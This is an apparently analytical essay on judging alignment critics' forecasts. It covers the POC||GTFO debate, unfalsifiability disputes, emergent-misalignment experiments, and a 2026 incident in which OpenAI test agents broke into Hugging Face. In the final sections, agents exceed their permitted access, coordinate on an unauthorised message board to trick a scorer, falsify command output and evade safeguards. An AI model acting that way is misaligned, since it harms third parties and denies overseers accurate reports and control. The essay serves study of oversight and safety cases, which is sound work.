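*POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism* (2023), a LessWrong post by the user lc, gives the best statement of the complaint that critics name no specific failure. "POC || GTFO" is a hackers' slogan, a rude way of telling someone to produce a proof of concept (a working demonstration of the flaw) or leave. "Wordcelism" is slang for relying too much on clever verbal argument.

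According to lc, security people produce a great many spurious warnings, partly because people remember the predicted disasters that happen and forget the others within a few years. Security people therefore benefit from listing everything that could go wrong and taking the credit when half of it does. Warnings also raise security researchers' salaries and give journalists a story, and the people who enter the field tend to believe already that security is terrible.

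The last reason is that beginners are bad at imagining defenders. They keep finding attacks that "almost" work and blame bad luck, when in fact an engineer foresaw the attack and blocked it. lc's example is Rowhammer, a way of corrupting a computer's memory by repeatedly reading neighbouring parts of it. In lc's view, most discoveries like this fail in practice because engineers at cloud companies deliberately chose small details that most security people have never heard of. Chess players call it "seeing ghosts" when a player who can't analyse a position imagines threats that aren't there.

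This is one person's account of the industry, and it isn't backed by a count of false warnings. But it is consistent with the experiment on 30 developers, in which those who reported more real vulnerabilities also reported more false ones.

lc tells a story to show what the slogan is good for. It is set in the 1980s and concerns fingerd, a small program that told people on a network who was using a computer. Somebody who has heard about memory errors at a party warns its developer that the C programming language lets attackers take over programs.

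In one version, the partygoer and the developer only talk. The partygoer guesses that an attacker could send an overlong message that overwrites the program's code. The developer promises to be careful and to make the memory holding that code read-only, which satisfies them both. But the guess was wrong about how the attack works, and years later most of the Internet goes down.

In the other version, the developer asks for a proof of concept. The partygoer spends eight weeks on it, discovers that the original idea was mistaken, and returns with an attack on a sample program that sets aside 64 bytes for a password but doesn't check the input's length. A longer input overwrites the stored location of the instruction the program will return to, so the attacker can make the program run instructions hidden in the input. The developer now knows what to defend against, and stops the computer from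 running anything stored in that area of memory.

The Internet goes down in this version too. Robert Morris, who in real life released a worm that attacked fingerd in 1988, works out how to assemble an attack from pieces of code already in memory. lc says that neither speaker had the security mindset, since someone with it would have changed the language or the compiler to make the error impossible. Demanding a demonstration corrected a false belief about the attack, but it did not lead anyone to the deeper idea of preventing the error altogether.

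The partygoer's bare claim that C would let attackers in was right in both versions. A developer who followed the slogan strictly would have dismissed this true warning if the partygoer had not had eight weeks to spare. lc accepts that a flaw may exist even if the person worried about it can't exploit it, but defends the rule as working better for large groups than abstract discussion does.

The best reply on behalf of alignment critics is that nobody can demonstrate a flaw in a system that doesn't exist yet. The partygoer could write a sample program because C compilers were available. Someone who expects an AI system to deceive its developers once it is much smarter than they are has no such system to test. One of lc's readers added that even the most advanced existing models were out of reach for nearly everyone outside the AI companies, and guessed that between 1,000 and 10,000 people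 in the world could do such work. The same reader doubted that the failures people worried about most could happen in current models.

The answer in the comments was that critics could at least try to build small examples of the failures they predict, using public models and ordinary tools. lc ranked a commercial product that acts against its maker's wishes as the best demonstration, followed by failures produced with standard tools, and then failures under deliberately strange conditions that stand in for greater ability. Another commenter thought researchers had already demonstrated some systems that learn the wrong goal in training, but that these demonstrations were weak because they differed in important ways from the deception people feared.

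This exchange conflates demonstrating a failure with describing one. It is fair to demand a working demonstration when the critic is talking about a method that people can run today. A critic can't be expected to provide one for later systems, but she can still say which assumption fails and how. ARC did this for almost 200 proposals without building any of the systems, and two readers ended the alarm over Chen's quantum algorithm by pointing to one faulty step. So the complaint is justified against a critic who neither demonstrates nor describes a flaw, but it is no reason to ignore a critic who has written her objection down.

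### Evidence that counts in only one direction

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) is a reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that today's training methods will give AI systems goals alien to ours, and that a powerful enough system will kill everyone in pursuing them. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company whose stated long-term goal is to automate all valuable work in the economy. They begin the essay by remarking that their critics say their work will destroy the world.

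The essay asks Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory that makes testable predictions about the systems that come before a hostile superintelligence, and doesn't require them to produce the superintelligence itself. It calls a theory without such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable".

Yudkowsky and Soares do offer evidence in the book's online supplement. They list six kinds of bad behaviour in recent AI systems, including blackmail in a test, cheating on programming tasks, antisemitic outbursts by the chatbot Grok, and conversations that drove users to delusion. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are human vices, and rare ones, so they don't suggest alien goals. Yudkowsky and Soares also write that a friendly chatbot is little evidence of friendly goals, because its developers repeatedly trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who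 brings home-made cookies to the office plans to poison everyone, which they say would be silly to believe without a specific reason.

Bad behaviour in a test can't be evidence for the theory that training produces alien goals unless good behaviour in the same test is evidence against it, though the good behaviour may be much weaker evidence. Suppose someone gives the theory a 50% chance. She thinks a model with alien goals would resort to blackmail in a certain test 60% of the time, and any other model 20% of the time. If the model resorts to blackmail, she should raise her estimate to 75%. If it doesn't, she should lower it to 33%.

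Barnett and colleagues also say that Yudkowsky and Soares habitually claim their theory was compatible with new facts all along. They say the two did this after failing to foresee that language models would appear, and again after failing to foresee that models as capable as today's would be so easy to make friendly.

*Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, by S.K., answers that essay almost line by line. S.K. argued that no existing AI system could survive without people or take over the world, so a system with either goal would gain nothing by trying, and we should not expect to catch one trying. S.K. thought some behaviour did look alien, such as several chatbots' obsession with spirals. S.K. also pointed out that Grok's outbursts followed an instruction from its developers not to avoid politically incorrect claims, so nobody had to trick it.

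The point about systems too weak to rebel is reasonable, but accepting it means granting part of the charge. If weak systems behave well whatever their goals are, their good behaviour can't distinguish the book's theory from its rivals. Barnett and colleagues wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares never make clear predictions in advance. S.K. replied with an argument for the theory, that there is no known goal one could safely give a powerful AI system, but did not name a prediction that came true.

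One reader of the copy of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* on the Effective Altruism Forum gave a better reply, writing that many arguments about AI risk have to be logical ones. If a person can find a way for a model to fake good behaviour during training, that is a reason to worry that later models could find it too, even if no current model can. The reader added that when researchers produce the behaviour in an experiment, sceptics dismiss it as artificial.

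Sceptics can make their own view untestable if they dismiss every laboratory demonstration as too contrived to count, because only a real disaster could then prove them wrong. Barnett and colleagues run some risk of this. They attribute all six kinds of bad behaviour to human vices. They treat models' odd responses to jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) as alien, but say that these reveal little about superintelligent systems, because there is no reason to expect such systems to face inputs chosen to trip them up.

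Whether a forecast can be tested also depends on which rival forecast it is compared with. Someone who warned 20 years ago that very capable AI was coming disagreed with people who thought it impossible in this century, and events can settle that disagreement. It is harder to settle one between Yudkowsky and Barnett this way, because both expect very capable AI and differ about the eventual outcome.

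Barnett and colleagues point to a stage at which the two theories should lead to different predictions. They expect a long middle period in which AI systems can resist human control in some circumstances but not in others, much as Microsoft is hard to shut down but can't conquer the world. Developers would then see problems and correct them, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a solution that works on systems too weak to overpower humanity will be tested for the first time on a system that can overpower it. Both sides could write down now what they expect in that middle period, such as how often a correction that works on one generation of models still works on the next.

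A bet would force people to commit themselves, but someone who wins by predicting the end of the world can't collect. On the forum, a sceptic offered bets of up to $10,000. A more worried reader suggested that the sceptic pay $1,000 in 2026 and get $2,000 back in 2035, adjusted for investment returns, if money still mattered. The discussion lapsed before they agreed on terms. The sceptic put the chance of not being repaid for ordinary reasons at about 25%, and the chance of human extinction this century far below 1%. The price of such a bet would therefore depend mostly on how far the two trusted each other.

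### Disagreement as proof of inability

Yudkowsky's dialogues say that people with the security mindset can notice when others lack it, but people without it can't notice when others have it. If a critic attributes every disagreement to a lack of the mindset, both agreement and disagreement confirm her view.

Her best reply is that the explanation is sometimes true. A person who can't follow a proof has no useful opinion about whether it is valid, however confident he is, and nobody thinks mathematicians are evasive for ignoring him.

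A mathematician can show a third person where the mistake in a proof is, and she can tell who follows proofs without considering whether they agree with her on the disputed point. A critic of alignment proposals could likewise fix her standard of skill before the argument starts. She might list 20 researchers she considers able to see fatal flaws, or accept an outside test, such as having broken published ciphers or machine-learning defences. Somebody else would then privately ask those people about a proposal she has rejected. If most of them reject it too, and other researchers don't, that supports her claim that skill explains the disagreement. If they are as divided as everyone else, lack of skill can't explain it.

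Christiano is already an awkward case for the claim. His method is to imagine how proposals could fail, so he can hardly be someone who thinks about failure only when prompted. Yet he thought there was perhaps an even chance that ELK has a solution.

The forum thread shows how easily each side can dismiss the other's views as self-interested. One reader could not take the essay in good faith because its authors' business depends on speeding up AI. Another answered that MIRI pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and that the money would stop if they announced that the risk was low. Barnett conceded that he stood to profit far more from his views than Yudkowsky did from his, but said he had argued for them publicly since at least 2023, before he had any intention of starting a company. Someone replied that motivated reasoning is largely self-deception, so this history couldn't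 rule it out.

That is true of everyone in the thread. An author's motives are a good reason to check what he says, but they can't replace the checking. A reader with a copy of the book can check most of what the essay says about it.

One commenter also complained that Yudkowsky was contemptuous, reporting that he had compared people to potted plants for expecting AGI to be more than 30 years away. The commenter thought it nearly impossible to answer him calmly. Rudeness doesn't affect whether he is right about alignment, but it may drive away the people most likely to find his mistakes, and their silence would then look like a lack of good objections.

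### Two critics who are right about equally often

Suppose there are 100 alignment proposals, 90 of them are flawed, and we somehow know which. Critic A rejects all 100. Critic B rejects 81 of the 90 flawed ones and 2 of the 10 sound ones.

| | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed proposals rejected | 90 of 90 | 81 of 90 |
| Sound proposals rejected | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Verdicts that are right | 90% | 89% |
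| Chance of a flaw after a rejection | 90% | 98% (81 of 83) |
| Chance of a flaw after an approval | never approves | 53% (9 of 17) |

A is right slightly more often than B, but A's verdicts are uninformative because A rejects every proposal. Each proposal had a 90% chance of being flawed before A's verdict and has the same chance afterwards. B's verdicts are informative because B rejects 90% of the flawed proposals and 20% of the sound ones. The usual measure of this is the likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which a verdict is given to flawed proposals divided by the rate for sound ones. The ratio is 1 for A's rejections and 4.5 for B's. Multiplying the original odds of 9 to 1 by 4.5 gives 40.5 to 1, so a proposal that B rejects has about a 98% chance of being flawed.

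To work out that ratio, we have to know how often a critic rejects sound proposals, and in alignment we don't, because of the asymmetry Herley described. When somebody demonstrates a flaw in a proposal the critic rejected, we can count the rejection as a success. But nobody can demonstrate that a proposal for very powerful AI is sound, so we never find out when she has rejected a good one. If B had rejected 9 of the 10 sound proposals instead of 2, the list of successes would be the same, but the rejections would be worthless as evidence.

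We can fill the gap for present systems if we accept a limited meaning of "sound", such as a defence keeping most of its accuracy through several years of attacks by skilled people. Athalye and colleagues' record on image classifiers is an example, because they reported the two defences they could not break as well as the seven they did.

Suppose someone uses these critics to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. She assumes that developers will follow one of the 100 plans, that a flawed plan has a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe, and that a sound plan has none. Before hearing any critic, she should put the risk at 27% (90% of 30%). If A rejects the plan, her estimate should stay at 27%. If B rejects it, her estimate should rise only to about 29%, but if B approves it, her estimate should fall to about 16%.

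When most proposals are flawed, a good critic's approval is much more informative than her rejection, which changes a reader's estimate only a little. A critic who has never approved anything has never provided that stronger evidence. If many rejections move a reader's estimate of the chance of a fatal outcome from 27% to 90%, the reader must also have revised the 30% chance that a flaw turns out to be fatal. The critic may have good arguments about that chance too, but a record of finding flaws in proposals doesn't test them.

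Hearing from more critics helps only if they judge independently. If three critics as good as B independently rejected a plan, the odds of a flaw would rise from 9:1 to about 820:1. If all three learned what to look for from the same essays, they may share the same false alarms, and the second and third rejections would add very little evidence.

These numbers are invented, and so to some extent are real estimates of the chance of doom. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts such estimates with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who in 1662 used parish death records to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before age six. Anyone with the same records could redo his sums. There are no records of what happened to worlds that followed each alignment plan, so a figure such as 27% can only summarise a person's assumptions. It can still help show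 which assumption matters most.

### Forecasts made before the result

A critic can build a track record on present systems by predicting experimental results before anyone publishes them. The best-known attempt to collect such predictions concerns a 2025 paper by Jan Betley and colleagues, who gave language models further training on examples of insecure code. The models then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, for instance by encouraging users to harm themselves or saying that AI should enslave people. The team called this "emergent misalignment".

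*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports that Betley's team surveyed experts before publishing and that the result was highly unexpected. That is evidence against foresight in the field as a whole, because people who study such failures did not predict a striking one in existing models. It would be more useful to know whether researchers with a reputation for seeing fatal flaws did better than the others, but the paper gives no breakdown.

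A survey about a single surprising failure also can't distinguish skill from indiscriminate pessimism. Critic A, who expects every experiment to reveal a disaster, would have passed. To identify critics like A, the survey has to include experiments in which nothing alarming happened.

Researchers have since argued about what the result was. In the open model that showed it most clearly, the code training had produced misaligned answers only 6% of the time, and a third of the model's answers were incoherent. Turner and Soligo's team trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports instead, and these models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time and were almost always coherent. The team found the effect in all nine models it tried, from three families.

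A commenter thought that this had made the problem too easy, since bad relationship advice is a much shorter step from bad medical advice than from bad code. The commenter also noted that on the questions Betley's team had fixed in advance, the rate was 5.7% for their main model and 5.2% for a model trained only to comply with harmful requests. The 20% figure that readers remembered came from different questions, which the team had selected. Turner and Soligo's team answered that the dispute was largely about what counts as "broad" misalignment.

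Later work has made this less clear. *Position* (2026), which argues that research on misalignment needs stronger evidence, describes models trained on odd but harmless preferences, some about art and some about excrement. Between 4.5% and 5.9% of their coherent answers counted as misaligned, compared with about 4% in an earlier study that trained on insecure code. If harmless oddities have the same effect as malicious examples, the original experiment may be weaker evidence about malice than it seemed. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites Schreiber and Goldstein, who tried to reproduce the effect in 12 open models and found it consistently in only two.

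Here, researchers did what lc asked and produced a working demonstration that other people could run. More than a year later, people still disagree about what it demonstrates. Their arguments are much better for having it, because they are about percentages and training data. But a proof of concept shows only that a failure can happen under certain conditions, and finding out which conditions matter takes further experiments. The experts in the survey may have been wrong to be surprised, or they may have been reacting fairly to a claim broader than the evidence.

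Forecasts also need to be compared with what other people expected at the time. A commenter on the forum disputed the idea that MIRI deserves credit for predicting how modern AI systems misbehave, such as by finding loopholes in the scoring rule their developers use. Researchers had run into this in the 1990s. In a paper from 1998, a simulated cyclist was rewarded for riding towards a goal but not penalised for riding away from it, so it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Later warnings that AI systems would exploit badly chosen rewards were right, but anyone who knew that literature would have said the same.

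A fair test would take few resources. A laboratory about to run 40 experiments on whether some training method goes wrong could ask a dozen well-known critics and a dozen other researchers to write down in which experiments it will. If the method goes wrong in 10 of them, a critic who predicts failure every time is right 10 times out of 40. One who predicts failure in 12 experiments, and is right about 8, catches 80% of the failures and raises a false alarm in 4 of the other 30 experiments, or about 13%. Her warnings would have a likelihood ratio of 6, a little better than B's. The results would arrive within weeks, which is the kind of feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought an expert needs before her intuition deserves trust.

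The test would cover only judgements about present models, which some critics believe reveal little about the systems they fear. These critics could still enter, because a critic with no special insight into today's models could give the same odds as everybody else, and a mediocre score would not contradict anything she had claimed.

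## How security practitioners and alignment researchers read the July 2026 Hugging Face attack

A rough substitute for such a test came in July 2026, when existing AI models failed in a way that both security practitioners and alignment researchers had reason to expect. We can compare what each group wrote beforehand with how it explained the failure afterwards.

While OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, some of the AI agents in the test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They got in on 11 July, and OpenAI did not find them until a security alert on 19 July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, as The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, and OpenAI acknowledged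 on 21 July that its models were responsible. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

OpenAI then let three outside researchers work at its offices for six days: Wijk and Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). According to Greenblatt's 2026 summary under the same title, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack. Judging by the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked, their most common purpose was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. The agents had already found a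 way to get the answers by cheating, but had wrongly concluded that the scorer would reject them. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores.

### What had failed

In a September essay on their site AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan wrote that security practitioners had largely blamed the companies for skipping basic precautions and saw no new milestone in AI hacking. The AI safety community, they wrote, had largely seen a crisis for alignment that would get worse as agents learned to reason covertly. In October, *TIME* described a clash between the two groups over how to keep AI under control and who gets to decide whether it is safe, under the headline *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds* (Booth, 2026).

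Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the security firm Abundant Security, told the *New York Times* that OpenAI's security was "about what you'd expect from a research lab that scaled at a blistering pace" and that the company cared more about beating its competitors (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026, *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*). The article also reports that in July, researchers at the security company Hacktron showed OpenAI a flaw that could have let them read its employees' Slack messages. One of them, Mohan Pedhapati, asked, "Why are you using Slack to build your nuclear Manhattan projects?" This flaw played no reported part in the attack, but it makes carelessness a more plausible explanation.

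Richard Barnes, an independent security researcher, thought his industry had faced a similar problem about ten years earlier, when automated bug-finding software appeared. Technology companies ran the software on their own systems and eventually prevented most attacks, he said in *Lehull a lepel* (2026), an article in the Hungarian newspaper Magyar Nemzet.

Alignment researchers were more worried by what the agents had been trying to do. In late July, Fortune (2026) suggested that the models may not even have considered their work cheating, and quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But in reasoning that OpenAI published in August, one agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and then weighed that against the goal of finding a solution. The attack continued even though at least some agents had recognized that it might be unauthorized.

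Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, told the *Times* that OpenAI seemed to have had "very bad security", and he also blamed careless training for the models' tendency to act this way. He was right to name both, because the attack required some agents to attempt it and OpenAI's barriers to fail. Either stronger barriers or better-behaved agents would have prevented it. Most people emphasised the part their own field knows how to fix, much as machine-learning workers turned to passwords and servers when interviewers asked them about attacks on their models.

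The attack did not fit the usual division between AI safety and AI security. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) assigns unintended harm to safety and malicious attacks to security. In July nobody at OpenAI intended harm, yet the agents did what malicious hackers do. This is close to what Yudkowsky's character Coral meant when she said that the enemy's search matters more than the enemy.

Some people departed from the usual view in their field. At the Black Hat security conference in August, Ben Hanson of the security firm Zenity compared governing AI "the same old way" to building the Maginot Line, the French border defences that the German army went around in 1940. SC Media (2026) reported his talk alongside one in which Carlini, who broke image-classifier defences and now works at Anthropic, told security people to rethink their problems. David Robinson, who had worked on safety at OpenAI,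 sounded more like a security practitioner. In People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*, he blamed a culture of speed and wanted laboratories to run "like nuclear power plants or busy airports".

The important disagreement is about whether such attacks will continue. If OpenAI was merely careless, proper precautions should end them, but if training tends to produce agents that look for a way round any obstacle, they should continue even after companies take more precautions. Events since July fit the alignment researchers' forecast slightly better. Frenkel and colleagues report that Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that models escaped their test environments and attacked other systems. In September, one of OpenAI's models got past safeguards the company had added after July.

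The same month, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and would push ahead without permission. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and its dangers, quoted her in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* and concluded, "This keeps happening, and it's going to keep happening."

A security practitioner can reply, perhaps correctly, that all four companies were careless and that OpenAI's new safeguards were still inadequate. But if every escape counts as proof that the precautions were inadequate, no event could show that adequate precautions fail. Herley's complaint about the "sufficiently motivated attacker" also applies to "adequate precautions".

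Independent evidence covers only part of the dispute. Under their agreement with OpenAI, the METR and Redwood researchers studied the agents' behaviour and reasoning, but not the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. They also did not establish why training had produced such agents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since said that finding the cause would require investigators to run the models themselves, reproduce the behaviour and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they would also remove parts of the data to see whether the behaviour changes.

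### Kapoor and Narayanan's position

Kapoor and Narayanan agreed with the security practitioners that OpenAI had protected itself badly and that known methods would have prevented the attack. But they did not think companies could control more capable agents just by applying 30-year-old security methods. They also agreed with the safety community that the problem was urgent, but rejected what they saw as its assumption that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic because it could do endless kinds of harm. They would rather identify particular dangers, such as hacking, and defend against each one.

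Coral would call this ordinary paranoia, since it deals with one danger at a time and depends on the list being complete. Herley would see a virtue in it, though, because people can test a defence against a named danger.

They also said they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are still developing and testing models, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They said they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at a particular skill, such as hacking, because they gave too little weight to how uneven its abilities are.

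Their original essay, from April 2025, called AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of", in a passage quoted by the blogger ayjay. According to a critic's summary in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, it also forecast that people would spend a growing share of their work controlling AI. In July 2026 too few people at OpenAI were doing that work. The essayists' misplaced confidence in companies was a mistake about organisations, and knowing more about hacking or neural networks would probably not have corrected it.

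Kapoor and Narayanan thought another of their forecasts had held up. They had predicted that trouble would become visible while agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. Greenblatt's summary gives this some support. Agents had deliberately falsified the output of a command in more than 7% of the transcripts, but the examples the investigators saw were tests that anyone would easily notice, and the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

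But we hear only about the agents that somebody caught. After the September escape, OpenAI searched its records and found other cases of unauthorised internet access that it had missed. It took a while to find those agents even though they may not have been trying to hide.

### Warnings written before July

METR came fairly close to predicting the attack. In February and March 2026 it assessed agents that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. According to URIBurner's summary of the *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, METR found that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents operate outside their developer's control. It also found that they could not make these deployments robust against active efforts to shut them down.

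METR said "plausibly", so a summer without incidents would also have been consistent with its claim. Its claim about shutdown was riskier, and it held up, because OpenAI was able to stop the agents once it understood what they were doing. But breaking into another company to get a better test score differs somewhat from the event METR described.

Two OpenAI employees were more specific about the weak point. Months before the attack, they emailed executives to say that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests, a claim the executives could have checked at once. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible. Frenkel and colleagues, who saw messages from the exchange, did not say whether the two employees worked in security or alignment, so the warning can't be credited to either field.

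Other staff had been complaining about OpenAI's security practices since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026). This supports the charge of carelessness, but four years of complaints would include a warning about almost any security failure.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Securing the Frontier* recalls that, during earlier alarms over AI, many people in cybersecurity were most concerned about the security of the laboratories and their models, and about the use of AI in attack and defence. The threats they had in mind were outsiders breaking in and people using AI to hack, whereas the agents in the July attack started inside and broke out.

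A forum post, *How do we convince more cybersecurity professionals to care*, suggests one reason. Its author tried to sell advice on AI security and found that most organisations cared about data privacy and regulations but had little interest in highly capable AI. Security practitioners may have been able to foresee problems that nobody would pay them to think about.

Alignment writers had long expected agents to escape and cause damage. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, called the attack the kind of "warning shot" that AI safety advocates had worried about. The attack fits well with Yudkowsky's argument that any powerful search will find loopholes. But the argument also fits the simulated cyclist of 1998, which rode in circles to collect rewards, so no one could have used it to single out OpenAI's tests in the summer of 2026 as the ones to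 watch.

The agents' earlier behavior was also a warning. One left a message for other agents on 12 May, and in late May an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, agent activity caused an outage, but the leaders who dealt with it did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported several signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on.

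Felten's rule was to distrust any odd result, even one that seems harmless. Someone who followed it in May would have needed the authority to stop the tests, but no theory of what AI systems want. We don't know how many odd results OpenAI's staff see in a normal month, so we can't say how many false alarms the rule would have caused.

### Safety cases and the safety story

On 28 September, OpenAI proposed a way to make such assumptions explicit. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* recommends structured safety documents before the company continues any "frontier reinforcement learning training run", in which its most advanced models learn from rewards. Ideally each document would be a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.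 Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

The idea is much like Coral's advice to write down the safety story, with every factual assumption in it. OpenAI's account of the attack suggests what such a story for the July tests might have had to include:

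| Assumption | What OpenAI later found |
|---|---|
| Agents that have no permission to use the internet can't reach it | One reached it on 26 May |
| Agents with separate tasks work alone | One left a note for others on 12 May |
| An agent that can't solve a task gives up | Agents rarely gave up, and 93% of the tasks they discussed on the message board were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved |
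| People who see a warning sign will tell those in charge | A team saw signs in late May, but the leaders handling the July outage didn't know what they meant |

Writing only "we have not given the agents internet access" would have repeated Amber's mistake of stating what she wanted to happen. A security practitioner would probably be quick to ask whether the agents could reach the internet, and an alignment researcher would probably be quick to ask whether they would give up. Neither field particularly trains people to ask whether a warning will reach the right manager.

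OpenAI's version of Coral's one-person exercise involves several people. According to Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, a second employee looks for flaws in the case, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the training. This resembles ARC's builder-breaker game, except that an objection can stop real work.

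Under such a rule, the two employees who warned about monitoring might at least have got a written answer. But the people with a veto all work for OpenAI and feel the same pressure to release models on time. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* also pointed out that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not deployment. Mowshowitz did not know whether the plan would be enough, but thought carrying it out fully would put the company "miles ahead of where we are today".

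Help Net Security's October article *Be a good AI ancestor* also asked for evidence: "Don't tell me your AI is responsible. Prove it." According to the article, cybersecurity had already supplied the playbook. Security practitioners and alignment researchers can therefore agree that a company should have to justify its confidence, even if they would look for different flaws in its argument.

By 18 November, OpenAI was describing safety cases in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) as a process it had already introduced. Before July, experts cited in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* had thought comprehensive safety cases for catastrophic risks were unlikely for at least four years. Both can be right if OpenAI's cases are not yet comprehensive. The company also accepted part of each explanation of the attack, writing that it should not rely only on isolating models and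 that it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm.

OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside assessors two days earlier. One of them, Apollo Research, will test four claims, which Mowshowitz quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- training did not reward models for subverting their developers;
- strong evaluations and staged attacks do not bring out subversion;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
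- their reasoning would give it away if they did.

These are factual claims, as Coral wanted, and evidence could contradict each of them. But if a model later misbehaves, someone can defend the claim about "strong" evaluations by saying that the evaluations were not strong enough. Mowshowitz welcomed the assessors but complained that they would not get the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

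On 30 November OpenAI proposed that all developers adopt shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. The proposal did not specify where the first limit would lie or what evidence would be enough, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an analysis published the next day. "Adequate" has the same fault as Amber's "too hard to guess", since its meaning depends on how much safety the speaker wants.
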